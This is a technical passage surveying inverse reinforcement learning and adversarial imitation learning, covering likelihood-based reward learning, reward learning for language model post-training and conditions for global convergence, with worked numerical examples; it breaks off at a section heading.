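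"Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning" starts from a duality result. Suppose a learner infers a cost from the expert, with a convex penalty on the cost, and then plans for that cost with an entropy bonus. The resulting policy comes as close as possible to the expert's occupancy measure, after allowing for the bonus, and the penalty determines how closeness is measured. With no penalty, the policy matches the expert's occupancy measure exactly. Exact matching is a bad idea when the expert's behaviour comes from a few recordings, because the learner must then avoid every state-action pair that the recordings miss.

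Ho and Ermon choose a penalty that turns the comparison into a classification problem. A discriminator $D(s,a)$ estimates the probability that a pair came from the learner and not from the expert. The objective is

$$\min_\pi\max_D\;\sum_{s,a}\mu_\pi(s,a)\log D(s,a)+\sum_{s,a}\mu_{\pi_E}(s,a)\log\big(1-D(s,a)\big)-\lambda H(\pi),$$

where $H(\pi)$ is the policy's discounted entropy and $\lambda$ sets the size of the bonus. For a fixed policy, the best discriminator is $D=\mu_\pi/(\mu_\pi+\mu_{\pi_E})$. The learner uses $\log D$ as its cost, so pairs that are typical of the expert are cheap.

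At $p=0.3$ in the left-right problem, the best discriminator outputs $0.3/1.3=0.23$ for going right at the start and $0.09/1.09=0.08$ for going right again on the second move. The costs of these state-action pairs are therefore $-1.47$ and $-2.49$. Pairs that the expert never uses have $D=1$ and a cost of zero, so going right lowers the cost at both moves.

With the best discriminator, the first two sums equal the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two occupancy measures, up to a constant. This divergence is zero only when the measures are identical, and it is convex in the learner's occupancy measure. In the left-right problem, it falls steadily as $p$ rises to 1.

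In large problems, both the policy and the discriminator are neural networks. Each iteration collects new trajectories, takes one gradient step to improve the discriminator and then one trust-region step to improve the policy. The optimization is no longer convex for either network. The discriminator is also only partly trained at any moment, so the policy improves against an approximation of the worst cost. Ho and Ermon look for a point where neither network can improve, but they don't prove that alternating these steps finds one. The method worked well in simulation, where the policy nearly always reached at least 70% of the expert's performance on the harder control tasks.

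After training, the discriminator is not much use as a reward. Once the learner matches the expert, $D=1/2$ on every state-action pair that either of them visits, so all those pairs get the same reward. Zeng and colleagues also point out that the discriminator depends heavily on the policy and environment used in training, so it usually can't be reused for a new task.

### Likelihood as a problem in two levels

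Someone who needs a reusable reward can instead maximise the likelihood of the demonstrations. The outer problem is to choose the reward parameters, and the inner problem is to find the best policy for them.

The inner solution satisfies $\log\pi_\theta(a\mid s)=Q_\theta(s,a)-V_\theta(s)$. Here $V_\theta(s)$ is the highest total of discounted rewards and bonuses that any policy can achieve from $s$, and $Q_\theta(s,a)=r(s,a;\theta)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)V_\theta(s')$. If we add up these log-probabilities along the expert's trajectories, each state value cancels against the one from the step before, and only the first remains:

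$$L(\theta)=\mathbb E_{\pi_E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t r(s_t,a_t;\theta)\Big]-\mathbb E_{s_0\sim\nu_0}\big[V_\theta(s_0)\big].$$

The expert's total is linear in the reward. $V_\theta$ is the maximum, over policies, of a total that is linear in the reward plus a bonus that doesn't depend on the reward, so $V_\theta$ is convex in the reward. The log-likelihood is therefore concave in the reward, and also in $\theta$ when the reward is linear in $\theta$.

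Zeng and colleagues derive the gradient,

$$\nabla L(\theta)=\mathbb E_{\pi_E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\nabla_\theta r(s_t,a_t;\theta)\Big]-\mathbb E_{\pi_\theta}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\nabla_\theta r(s_t,a_t;\theta)\Big].$$

Following the gradient raises the reward where the expert goes and lowers it where the learner goes. In the two-state example with a reward of $\theta$ in B, without the factor $1-\gamma$, the expert's discounted time in B is 1 and the learner's is $\sigma(\theta/2)$. The gradient is the expert's time minus the learner's, which is 0.5 at $\theta=0$ and 0.12 at $\theta=4$.

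The obvious method solves the inner problem completely before every change to the reward, which is expensive. Zeng and colleagues instead alternate single steps:

1. Evaluate the current policy under the current reward, including the bonus.
2. Improve the policy once, by making the probability of each action proportional to $\exp Q(s,a)$.
3. Draw one trajectory from the expert's recordings and one from the new policy.
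4. Compute the discounted sum of reward gradients along each trajectory, and move $\theta$ by a small multiple of the difference.

The policy is never quite optimal for the current reward. But repeated improvement converges quickly when the reward is fixed, so the policy can stay close to optimal if the reward changes slowly enough. Zeng and colleagues prove that after $K$ iterations, with step sizes proportional to $1/\sqrt K$, the average squared gradient is of order $1/\sqrt K$. With a linear reward, the method therefore converges to the global optimum, but with a neural-network reward it is guaranteed to converge only to a stationary point. The proof also assumes that step 1 is exact, whereas in large problems Zeng and colleagues replace steps 1 and 2 with a few updates of a neural-network policy.

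Economists found another way to avoid the inner problem, and Sanghvi, Usami and colleagues (2021) compare it with the exact approach in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Explicit Policy Estimates*. The conditional choice probability (CCP) method estimates the expert's policy directly from the data and computes action values as if the agent would follow that estimate from the next step on. These values are linear in the reward, so with a linear reward the outer problem is still concave, but it only approximates the original one. The nested pseudo-likelihood method repeats the procedure, each time using the policy it has just learned as the new estimate. It converges to the exact answer if the first estimate is close enough.

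On a 64 by 64 grid, the exact method took 10,699 seconds, nested pseudo-likelihood took 341 and CCP took 104. All three recovered similar rewards when there were plenty of demonstrations. With few demonstrations, the exact method was clearly better on a grid where three features described every state, because a few trajectories were enough to estimate the expert's feature averages. The other two methods also need a good estimate of the expert's policy, which takes more data.

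### Fitting the reward only near the demonstrations

In continuous problems, such as controlling a robot arm, the inner problem may be too hard to solve exactly even once. Levine and Koltun avoid solving it by considering only small changes to the demonstrated path.

They assume that the environment is deterministic and that the task has a fixed length. Let $u$ be the list of all $d$ numbers that make up the expert's actions, and let $R(u)$ be the total reward they produce. As in the previous method, the expert tends to choose better actions but sometimes errs, with

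$$P(u)=\frac{e^{R(u)}}{\int e^{R(\tilde u)}\,d\tilde u}.$$

The integral covers every possible sequence of actions, which makes it intractable. Levine and Koltun replace $R$ with a quadratic approximation around the demonstration, using its gradient $g$ and its matrix of second derivatives $H$. The integral then has a closed form, and the log-likelihood becomes

$$\log P(u)\approx\tfrac12\,g^\top H^{-1}g+\tfrac12\log|-H|-\tfrac d2\log 2\pi.$$

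Near a peak, $H$ is negative definite, so the first term penalises any slope. The next term favours sharp peaks. A reward therefore scores well if the demonstration lies near the top of a sharp peak, even if the reward is higher elsewhere.

Suppose the expert chooses a single number, and the reward is $-\tfrac k2(u-m)^2$ with unknown $m$ and $k$. If the expert chooses 1.0 and then 1.2, the best fit is $m=1.1$ and $k=100$. The peak is at the average choice, and it is steeper when the choices vary less. The approximation is exact here because the reward is quadratic.

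If the reward is a weighted sum of features, $g$ and $H$ are linear in the weights, and the approximate log-likelihood is concave wherever $-H$ is positive definite. The fit then has no local optima of its own, even if the expert's path is only a local optimum. The search has to start from weights that put every demonstration on a peak, because the formula doesn't hold in a valley. Levine and Koltun add an artificial feature that curves downwards everywhere, give it enough weight to turn every valley into a peak, and then gradually reduce that weight to zero.

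A navigation test compared the method with maximum entropy IRL, which uses the full likelihood on a discretised version of the problem. When the demonstrations were only locally optimal, maximum entropy IRL did not converge to the right policy however many examples it had. The local method did converge, with enough examples from different starting points and suitable features to fill in the reward between the demonstrated paths.

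The method needs features with derivatives, so it works badly with abrupt events such as collisions. It also wastes information when the expert is globally optimal. An expert who passes up a tempting alternative route reveals something about that route, but the local approximation does not take that route into account.

### Where local optima come from

In the left-right problem, the payoff is linear in the occupancy measure. If a learner that always goes left could shift 10% of its probability to "two rights", its payoff would rise from 0.8 to 0.82. But it can only change $p$. At $p=0.1$ it makes two rights 1% of the time and two lefts 81% of the time, and the payoff falls to 0.66. The probabilities of successive actions multiply, so even when the payoff rises steadily along a path of occupancy measures, there may be no small change in the policy's parameters that follows that path.

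The policy class is also too restricted, since no value of $p$ produces two rights half the time and two lefts the other half. Giving each of the three states its own probability of going right fixes this, but the learner can still get stuck. If all three probabilities start at 0.2 and the learner follows the slope of the payoff in small steps, the probability of an initial right falls to zero. By then, the probability of going right after a right has risen only to about 0.24. It stops changing because the learner no longer visits the state where it applies, so the slope there is zero. The payoff is stuck at 0.8, this time on a plateau. A wider spread of starting states would keep the learner visiting that state.

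A neural-network reward can get stuck even when the inner problem is solved exactly. In the two-state example, let the reward in B be $v\max(0,u)$, about the smallest possible neural network, with adjustable weights $u$ and $v$. If $u=-1$, the reward is zero whatever $v$ is, and it stays zero if $u$ changes slightly. The gradient is zero, so a gradient method never changes the weights, although $u=v=2$ would give a reward of 4 and fit the expert much better. Larger networks have many such units, which are less likely to all be stuck at zero at once.

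Errors in solving the inner problem can also cause errors in the outer one. In the left-right problem, let the reward for two rights be an unknown $\theta$, keep the reward for two lefts at 0.8, and leave out the entropy bonus. At $p=0$, the learner's slope is $-1.6$ for every $\theta$, so it stays there. The outer gradient is the expert's frequency of two rights minus the learner's, which is $1-0=1$. The outer loop therefore keeps raising $\theta$ until it reaches any cap. Since any value above 0.8 would already have made the expert optimal, the error comes entirely from the planner. Ho and colleagues, whose own algorithms have no inner planning problem, note that methods with one lose even their guarantee of a local optimum when they solve it only approximately.

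The entropy bonus can remove the trap, but it can also lower the payoff. At full strength, with the original payoffs, it leaves only one maximum, at about $p=0.55$. The payoff there is 0.46, which is less than the payoff from being stuck at $p=0$.

### Learning rewards for language models

Developers usually train a language model on example responses and then improve it with a reward model learned from human comparisons between responses. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) notes that these comparisons are noisy and expensive, and that collecting them can raise privacy problems. Several recent methods therefore learn the reward from the example responses alone.

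Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *From Demonstrations to Rewards*, use the two-level likelihood. The prompt $x$ is the state and the whole response $y$ is a single action. A penalty for moving away from a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ replaces the entropy bonus, and the inner problem has the solution

$$\pi_\theta(y\mid x)=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y;\theta)}}{\sum_{y'}\pi_{\text{ref}}(y'\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y';\theta)}}.$$

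The formula is exact, but the sum has too many terms to compute. Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, stress that this kind of model assumes a complete list of the available responses. They put Llama 3's vocabulary at 128,000 tokens, or word fragments. That allows about $10^{511}$ sequences of 100 tokens. The inner problem therefore has to be solved approximately, by reinforcement learning.

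The method alternates between improving the language model against the current reward and updating the reward. To update the reward, Zeng, Liu and colleagues pair each demonstration with a response from the current model and train the reward to score the demonstration higher. This pushes the reward in much the same direction as the likelihood gradient, but the objective differs because it gives more weight to pairs the reward ranks wrongly.

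They prove a bound on sampling error. With 10,000 demonstrations and 95% confidence, the average log-likelihood on the data differs from its true value by at most 0.014 times a constant that covers the range of the rewards and of the reference model's log-probabilities. The bound has no term for the size of the reward model, so it can only apply to a reward fixed in advance, whereas training chooses the reward using the same data. It also doesn't show that training finds the best reward. Zeng, Liu and colleagues say that training can converge to "the optimal solution" if every policy update is an improvement, but they cite earlier work for this and don't prove it for their algorithm. For neural-network rewards, the 2022 theorem on the two-level likelihood guarantees only convergence to a stationary point.

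Even a global optimum would not necessarily improve on ordinary supervised training. If the reward can be any function of prompt and response, every policy with the same possible responses as the reference model is optimal for some reward, namely $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$. The highest achievable likelihood of the demonstrations is then the same as in supervised training. Any advantage has to come from the limits of the reward model or from the training process, such as learning from the model's own responses.

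Experiments showed some advantage. A 1-billion-parameter summarisation model's win rate against a 6.9-billion-parameter model rose from 24% to 33%. But the larger model had written the demonstrations after training on human preferences, so they already reflected those preferences. In a test with dialogue data, a 7-billion-parameter reward model's average accuracy on a standard benchmark rose from 56% to 70%, but its accuracy on the safety questions fell from 62% to 49%.

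*Beyond Imitation* (2025) treats each token as a separate action and shows that supervised training is a form of IRL. Under standard assumptions, its objective is equivalent to a simplified version of inverse soft-Q learning, a method that represents reward and policy together through action values. The trained model then provides a reward for every token, which can be used for further reinforcement learning. The equivalence of the objectives doesn't establish that training a neural network reaches the optimum of either one. *Self-Rewarding PPO* (2025) also starts with supervised training and continues with reinforcement learning on the model's own responses, without preference data. It argues that the result is more effective and robust, but not that it is optimal.

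Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal (2026), in *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans*, return to something closer to a small cost class. Their method, PARED, describes each response by a few features and trains a lightweight discriminator to separate demonstrations from the model's own responses. The discriminator provides an explicit reward that people can interpret. They report improvements from using it to choose among finished responses and from using it for reinforcement learning, both with and without supervised training beforehand. If the discriminator is a logistic regression on the features, fitting it to a fixed set of responses is a convex problem. Choosing the best of a finite list of responses is also exact, since it only requires scoring each one. Reinforcement learning against the same reward still changes the language model's weights by gradient steps, which are not guaranteed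 to reach a global optimum.

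## Checking whether a gradient method will reach the global optimum

A gradient method can stop short of the global optimum, but for some problems there is a proof that it won't. The proofs depend on how the policy or reward is parametrised, which states training starts from, and what is already known about the expert. Most of these conditions can be checked before training. If one fails, the method may still find the global optimum, but the proof no longer guarantees it.

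### A free probability for every state and action

Guan, Xu and Liang (2020), in *When Will Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning Algorithms Attain Global Convergence*, proved a result of this kind for adversarial imitation, in which the learner improves its policy against the reward that makes it look worst. The learner has a separate adjustable probability for every action in every state, and $\theta$ is the list of all these probabilities. It minimises

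$$g(\theta)=\max_{\alpha}\big[J_\alpha(\pi_E)-J_\alpha(\pi_\theta)-\psi(\alpha)\big],$$

where $\alpha$ determines the reward, $J_\alpha$ is a policy's score under that reward, and $\psi$ is a penalty on $\alpha$. Without the penalty, $g$ is the apprenticeship gap.

The function $g$ is not convex, but it has a weaker property called gradient dominance. For some constant $C$ and every $\theta$,

$$g(\theta)-g(\theta^*)\;\le\;C\,\max_{\bar\theta}\;(\theta-\bar\theta)\cdot\nabla g(\theta).$$

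The left-hand side is the optimisation gap. The maximum on the right is the largest decrease that moving to another allowed policy $\bar\theta$ would bring if the slope stayed constant. At a stationary point this decrease is zero, so the gap is zero too. Every smooth convex function satisfies the inequality with $C=1$. A function that needs a larger $C$ may be non-convex in places, but its stationary points are still global minima.

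To see where $C$ comes from, hold the reward fixed. Let $G(s)$ be the most the learner could gain in state $s$ by changing its action once and then returning to its policy. The gap between the learner and the best policy is at most the average of $G(s)$ over the states that the best policy visits. The decrease predicted by the slope is the average of $G(s)$ over the states that the learner visits. So $C$ never has to exceed the largest ratio between the time the best policy spends in a state and the time the learner spends there. The learner spends at least a share $(1-\gamma)\nu_0(s)$ of its time in each state $s$, so

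$$C=\frac{1}{(1-\gamma)\min_s\nu_0(s)}$$

is always large enough. On a 16 by 16 grid with every starting state equally likely and $\gamma=0.99$, this constant is 25,600. If any state has a starting probability of zero, it is infinite. There may still be no trap in that case, but the proof no longer rules one out.

The left-right problem does have a trap, even when each state has its own probability of going right. With probabilities $p$ at the start, $q$ after a right and $u$ after a left, the payoff is

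$$J=pq+0.8(1-p)(1-u).$$

As before, a learner that always goes left is stuck at 0.8. The slope predicts no improvement there, but the gap is 0.2, so no constant $C$ satisfies the inequality.

Now suppose 10% of training runs start in the state "after a right". The training objective becomes $0.9J+0.1q$, and its slope in $q$ is always at least 0.1. If all three probabilities start at 0.2, $p$ first falls to zero as before, but $q$ keeps rising. Once $q$ passes 0.8, going right at the start has a higher expected reward than going left, and $p$ rises to 1. With 1% of runs starting in that state, escaping takes about ten times as long. At the point where training previously got stuck, the ratio of the gap to the predicted improvement is 2.8 when 10% of runs start in that state and 20.8 when 1% do.

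The separate probabilities matter as much as the wider starts. If the learner has to use one $p$ in all three states, the slope at $p=0$ is still $-1.34$ even with the wider starts, so the learner stays there.

In imitation learning, the expert's score has to use the same starting states as the learner's, so someone has to record the expert starting from all of them, including states a good expert would normally avoid.

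### From a known reward to the worst reward

The argument so far applies to a fixed reward, but in adversarial imitation the worst reward changes with the policy. Guan and colleagues extend it in two steps. First, they fix the reward that is worst for the current policy. The lowest objective value achievable under that reward is at most the overall optimum $g(\theta^*)$, because the optimal policy's value under that reward is no higher than its value under its own worst reward, which is $g(\theta^*)$. The gap in $g$ is therefore no larger than the gap for the fixed reward. Second, the gradient of $g$ equals the gradient for that reward, so the inequality also holds for $g$ with the same $C$.

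The second step requires the worst reward to be unique. Guan and colleagues assume that the objective is strongly concave in $\alpha$, so it curves downwards at least as fast as some fixed parabola. They list linear rewards as a special case, but a linear function has no curvature, so the penalty must supply it. For example, suppose the weights $w$ have length at most 1 and the penalty is $\tfrac{\kappa}{2}\|w\|^2$. Close to a perfect match, the objective is then the squared distance between the two vectors of feature expectations, divided by $2\kappa$. Its slope falls to zero at the solution, so a learner with a fixed step size can settle there instead of jumping back and forth.

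The penalty also loosens the guarantee. A policy within $\varepsilon$ of the optimum can have a true gap as large as $\varepsilon$ plus the largest possible penalty, which is $\kappa/2$ here. A smaller $\kappa$ reduces this slack but requires smaller steps in the projected gradient method. For neural-network rewards, the penalty may have to be very large to make the objective strongly concave, so the theorem doesn't cover most discriminators that people train.

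All the algorithms Guan and colleagues analyse nearly solve for the worst reward before each policy update. The table omits constants and logarithms, and the errors are in total discounted reward, without the factor $1-\gamma$.

| Policy update | Error after $T$ updates | Samples for an error of $\varepsilon$ |
|---|---|---|
| Projected gradient | $1/\big((1-\gamma)^3\sqrt T\big)$ | $\varepsilon^{-4}$ |
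| Frank-Wolfe | $1/\big((1-\gamma)^3\sqrt T\big)$ | $\varepsilon^{-4}$ |
| TRPO | $1/\big((1-\gamma)^2\sqrt T\big)$ | $\varepsilon^{-3}$ |
| TRPO with an entropy bonus | $1/\big((1-\gamma)^3T\big)$ | $\varepsilon^{-2}$ |
| Natural gradient | $1/\big((1-\gamma)^2\sqrt T\big)$, plus a fixed error | $\varepsilon^{-4}$ |

One more decimal place of accuracy takes 10,000 times as many samples with projected gradients and 100 times as many with TRPO and an entropy bonus, though the bonus also changes the objective. The bounds apply to the average over all $T$ policies, not to the last one. They are also far from practical, since at $\gamma=0.99$ the projected gradient method needs $10^{12}$ updates before its bound falls to 1, even with the missing constants set to 1.

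TRPO can escape the left-right trap without a wider range of starting states. The version that Guan and colleagues analyse multiplies each action's probability by $e^{\eta Q(s,a)}$ and rescales the results, where $\eta$ is the step size and $Q(s,a)$ is the action's value. This update doesn't depend on how often the learner visits $s$. A learner that starts with all three probabilities at 0.2 therefore raises $q$ even if it has stopped going right. But it has to estimate $Q$ in states it doesn't visit, which again requires a simulator that can start in any state.

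The natural gradient method rescales the gradient to account for how strongly each parameter affects the policy. Its theorem covers any sufficiently smooth policy, including some neural networks, but the guarantee includes a fixed error. This error depends on how well a change in the parameters can favour the better action in every state at once. In the left-right problem with a single small $p$, going left is better at the start and going right is better after having gone right, so no change in $p$ can favour both. The theorem still holds, but its error term is so large that the learner can still be stuck.

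### Rewards that are linear in the features

The previous section showed that, in the likelihood objective, the values of later states cancel along the expert's trajectories, leaving the expert's expected reward minus the value of the starting state. This difference is concave if the reward is linear in its features, so any stationary point is then a global optimum.

Zeng and colleagues reach the same conclusion through duality. Maximising this likelihood is the dual of finding the most random policy whose feature expectations match the expert's, and a dual problem of this kind is always concave.

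The cancellation assumes an average over everything that could have happened to the expert. With a finite set of recordings, some of the values don't cancel. Zeng, Hong and Garcia (2024), in *Structural Estimation of Markov Decision Processes in High-Dimensional State Space*, derive what is left over,

$$\sum_{t}\gamma^{t+1}\Big(\mathbb E_{s'\sim P(\cdot\mid s_t,a_t)}\big[V_\theta(s')\big]-V_\theta(s_{t+1})\Big),$$

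averaged over the recordings. This is the expected value of the next state minus the value of the state that actually came next. The expected value is convex in $\theta$, so it can spoil the concavity if the recorded transitions don't balance it.

A single recording is enough to show this. Suppose an agent either stays at home or walks to a shop that is open half the time. If the shop is open, the agent buys one of two goods, with rewards $\theta$ and $-2\theta$. All other rewards are zero, there are no further choices, and $\gamma=0.5$. An open shop has value $V=\log(e^{\theta}+e^{-2\theta})$, including the entropy bonus. Walking to the shop has value $x=V/4$, because the chance that it is closed and the discount each halve $V$, so the agent goes with probability $\sigma(x)$.

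The recording shows the agent walking to the shop and finding it closed. The log-likelihood is $\log\sigma(x)$, which is lowest at $\theta=0.23$ and rises in both directions. If $\theta$ must lie between $-3$ and 3, there is a global maximum of $-0.20$ at $\theta=-3$ and a local maximum of $-0.39$ at $\theta=3$. The trip suggests that one of the goods is worth a lot to the agent, but it doesn't show which one. A gradient method that starts at $\theta=1$ ends at the local maximum.

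Now add a second recording, in which the shop is open and the agent buys the first good. The average log-likelihood becomes

$$\log\sigma(x)+\tfrac14\theta-\tfrac14V=\tfrac14\theta-\log(1+e^x),$$

which is concave. The values cancel because the shop was open in exactly half of the recordings, matching its true probability.

Zeng and colleagues avoid the problem by dropping the leftover term. They maximise the recorded rewards minus the starting value, which is concave for any data if the reward is linear. With only the first recording, this objective is $-\log(1+e^x)$, which is highest at $\theta=0.23$, where an open shop is worth least. Maximising it therefore suggests that the agent has little interest in the goods, while maximising the likelihood suggests a strong interest, but one trip is weak evidence for either conclusion.

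The two objectives get closer with more data. For rewards between 0 and 1, $\gamma=0.9$ and 95% confidence, Zeng and colleagues' formula gives about 74,000 as the number of recordings needed to bring the log-likelihood within 0.1 of its value at the true parameters. Like the sampling bound for language models in the previous section, the formula treats the fitted reward as fixed in advance, so a valid bound would probably require more data as the number of features grows.

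### Missing and unknown discounts

Many likelihoods weight every recorded step equally instead of weighting step $t$ by $\gamma^t$. The value of each later state then appears with weight $\gamma$ from the step before and weight $-1$ from its own step, which leaves $-(1-\gamma)V$. This term is still concave.

The value of the recording's final state causes trouble because no later step cancels it. After 100 steps at $\gamma=0.9$, its weight is about 0.00003 with discounting and 0.9 without. Without discounting, mismatches between expected and recorded transitions also keep their full weight, however late they occur.

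Zeng and colleagues mention one real data set for which the undiscounted likelihood is not concave, the "Group 2" data from John Rust's 1987 study of when a bus company replaces its engines. They state this in one sentence, without proof or figures. A function that isn't concave can still have only one peak, so their claim doesn't show that a gradient method would get stuck on Rust's data.

An unknown discount factor is a more serious problem. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons* (Yao, Pan and colleagues, 2024) studies experts who share a reward but plan with different, unknown discount factors. For example, some doctors take patients off a ventilator sooner than others. The flow constraints now multiply an unknown discount factor by an unknown occupancy measure, so the problem is no longer concave and the duality no longer holds. Yao and colleagues also show that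 the parameters with the highest likelihood may not reproduce the experts' policies, even if other parameters would.

This can happen with just one expert. In the two-state example, suppose we know that the reward is 4 in B and 0 in A, but not that $\gamma=0.5$. The expert heads for B 88% of the time. For a trial value of $\gamma$, the expected log-likelihood is

$$\frac{0.88\log\sigma(4\gamma)+0.12\log\sigma(-4\gamma)}{1-\gamma}.$$

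The weighted sum of log-probabilities is $-0.73$ at the true value, $\gamma=0.5$, but $-0.58$ at $\gamma=0.26$, where the fitted agent heads for B only 74% of the time. Log-probabilities are negative, so a smaller $\gamma$ raises the sum by giving less weight to later steps. Fixing the weights in advance would move the maximum back to 0.5 in this example.

Yao and colleagues instead hold the discount factors fixed, solve the remaining concave problem, and search over the discount factors in an outer loop. With three experts, a grid search in steps of 0.01 would require solving the inner problem a million times, so they use Bayesian optimisation, which uses the results of earlier trials to choose each new one. In a small test problem, it converged within 50 trials. The inner solutions are global optima, but the outer search isn't guaranteed to find the best discount factors in a limited number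 of trials.

### Very wide neural networks

Neural-network rewards are not linear in their weights, but very wide networks come close. Zhang and colleagues use this to extend the concavity result. Their reward network has two layers and $m$ units:

$$r(x;\theta)=\frac1m\sum_{j=1}^m b_j\max(0,\theta_j\cdot x).$$

Here $x$ is a unit vector that describes the state and action. Each $b_j$ is set randomly to 1 or $-1$ and stays fixed. Training changes only the weights $\theta_j$, which start at random values.

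A unit is on when $\theta_j\cdot x$ is positive and off otherwise. As long as no unit switches, the reward is exactly linear in the weights. If training moves the weight vector a distance $B$, a typical unit's weights move by about $B/\sqrt m$ or less, so only units that started near the switching point are likely to switch, and their share shrinks as the network gets wider. Zhang and colleagues prove that, for a fixed policy, the objective satisfies the tangent inequality for concave functions up to an error of order $1/\sqrt m$. In the limit of infinite width, every stationary point is a global optimum.

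A wider network is also less likely to fail because of units stuck at zero. In the two-state example, a gradient method can keep raising the reward in B if at least one unit is on there and has $b_j=1$. Each unit has a one in four chance of starting this way. A network with one unit therefore fails three times out of four, but one with 64 units fails only about once in a hundred million times.

The guaranteed convergence is very slow. The main algorithm updates the action values and the reward once each per iteration, and after $K$ iterations the average squared gradient is of order $K^{-1/8}$, plus an error that depends on the width. Reducing the squared gradient to $\varepsilon$ therefore takes on the order of $\varepsilon^{-8}$ iterations, or 100 million for $\varepsilon=0.1$ if the constants are 1. With the tangent inequality alone, reducing the optimisation gap itself to $\varepsilon$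 requires a squared gradient of order $\varepsilon^2$, which takes about $\varepsilon^{-16}$ iterations.

Zhang and colleagues present this algorithm as needing less computation than a nested version that makes more and more action-value updates for each change to the reward. By their bounds, the nested version needs about $\varepsilon^{-4}$ changes to the reward and $\varepsilon^{-8}$ action-value updates in total. Both versions therefore need the same order of action-value updates, and the nested version changes the reward far less often.

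The proof also assumes that every policy eventually visits states at stable frequencies, that those frequencies are not too concentrated, and that the approximate action values have a single solution. Zhang and colleagues call the last assumption strong, and it would be hard to verify for a real problem.

Because the formula divides by the width $m$, moving the weights a distance $B$ changes the network's output by at most $B/\sqrt m$. The proof keeps the action-value network within a fixed $B$ of its starting weights, so the wider the network is, the less it can represent. Letting $B$ grow with $\sqrt m$ would fix this, but it would also make the theorem's error terms grow. Proofs of this kind usually divide by $\sqrt m$, which avoids the problem, so the formula may contain a slip. The estimate of how much data the method needs may also be wrong. It falls with the square of the width, so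 a wide enough network would need only one demonstration.

Networks used in practice are quite different from the one in the theorem. In their experiments, Zhang and colleagues used two hidden layers of 64 units and trained the policy with soft actor-critic, a different algorithm from the one they analysed. One of the theorem's error terms is of order $m^{-1/4}$, where $m$ is the network's width. The value of $m^{-1/4}$ is 0.35 for 64 units and falls to 0.1 only at 10,000. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge the required width as a limitation.

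The method still worked well in simulated robot control. The policy learned from a single expert trajectory scored 5,075 on the Half-Cheetah task, where the expert scored 5,098, and 4,920 on Ant, where the expert scored 5,926. These scores show that the policy was good, but not whether the reward was a global optimum of the likelihood. A network that stays nearly linear also can't learn new features, and learning them is usually the reason for choosing a neural network.

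### Learning the action values directly

Kang, Yoganarasimhan and Jain (2025), in *An Empirical Risk Minimization Approach for Offline Inverse RL*, learn the action values $Q(s,a)$ first and work out the reward afterwards. They need only recorded transitions and don't have to estimate the transition probabilities. Their objective has two terms:

$$\min_Q\;\mathbb E_{\pi_E}\Big[-\log\pi_Q(a\mid s)+\mathbf 1\{a=a_s\}\big(r(s,a)+\gamma\,\mathbb E[V_Q(s')]-Q(s,a)\big)^2\Big].$$

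Here $\pi_Q(a\mid s)$ is proportional to $e^{Q(s,a)}$, and $V_Q(s)$ is the logarithm of the sum of $e^{Q(s,a)}$ over all actions. Each state has one "anchor action", $a_s$, whose reward is already known. The indicator $\mathbf 1\{a=a_s\}$ is 1 for that action and 0 for the others.

The first term fits the expert's choices. It determines the differences between action values within each state but not their overall level, since adding the same number to every action's value leaves the policy unchanged. The second term sets the level by requiring the anchor action's value to be consistent with its known reward. Together the two terms determine $Q$ in every state the expert reaches, and the other rewards follow from $r(s,a)=Q(s,a)-\gamma\,\mathbb E[V_Q(s')]$.

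In the two-state example with a reward of 4 in B, the expert heads for B 88% of the time, so the value of going to B exceeds the value of going to A by 2 in both states. Suppose the anchor action is "go to A", whose true reward is 0 in state A and 4 in state B. Given these anchor rewards, the method correctly returns 0 and 4 for "go to B" as well. If someone wrongly sets the anchor rewards to zero in both states, the method returns a reward of 2 for "go to B" in each state. Both results explain the expert's choices equally well and reach the global minimum of the objective, but only the correct anchor rewards give the true reward.

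The convergence guarantee rests on the Polyak–Łojasiewicz (PL) condition, a relative of gradient dominance. A function $f$ with minimum $f^*$ satisfies it if, for some positive constant $\kappa$,

$$\tfrac12\|\nabla f\|^2\;\ge\;\kappa\,(f-f^*).$$

A zero gradient again means that there is no gap. Kang and colleagues show that each of the two terms satisfies this condition. The gradients of two such terms can still cancel at a point where neither term is at its minimum, so they also prove that this doesn't happen with their objective.

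The condition needs limits on the action values. In the two-state example, the first term depends on the difference in value between the two actions. If that difference can range from $-10$ to 10, the largest constant that works for this term is about 0.009, and it shrinks towards zero as the range grows. If the expert always heads for B, the term keeps falling as the difference increases and never reaches a minimum. With a neural network, changes to the weights must also be able to move the action values in the directions that matter, which is impossible if all the units are stuck at zero.

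The second term is hard to estimate from recordings. Suppose an action has no reward and the discounted value of the next state is 0 or 2 with equal probability. The correct action value is the average, 1, but it is off by 1 on every recorded transition, so the average squared error is 1 instead of 0. Kang and colleagues correct for this with an inner maximisation, and alternate gradient steps on the inner and outer problems. They give an optimisation error of order $1/\sqrt T$ after $T$ iterations and a statistical error of order $1/\sqrt N$ with $N$ samples.

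Besides the anchor rewards, the method requires the correct discount factor and an expert who chooses actions with probabilities proportional to $e^{Q(s,a)}$. None of this is necessary only to imitate the expert. Optimizing the first term alone is ordinary supervised imitation, which Kang and colleagues describe as a strictly easier problem.

They report that the method matched or outperformed existing methods on simulated versions of Rust's bus-engine problem, including one with a very large state space. A company could look up the cost of replacing an engine, so an anchor reward is plausible there. In driving, for example, it is harder to see which action would have a known reward in every state.

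## Measuring how far a solution is from the global optimum

The convergence proofs don't cover most neural-network learners, so someone who trains one usually doesn't know how far the learned policy is from the best one. There are four ways to find out, listed from the strongest evidence to the weakest.

| Method | What it requires | What it gives |
|---|---|---|
| Exact solver | A version of the problem small enough for a linear program | The optimisation gap on that small version |
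| Duality bound | The lowest achievable cost under one fixed cost function | An upper limit on the gap in the actual problem |
| Theory of local optima | A convex policy class and suitable starting states | An upper limit on the gap of every local optimum, usually very loose |
| Restarts | Several complete training runs | A lower limit on the gap of the worse runs |

When the objective is the apprenticeship gap, the optimisation gap is the learner's apprenticeship gap minus the smallest one that any policy can reach.

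### Comparing with an exact solver

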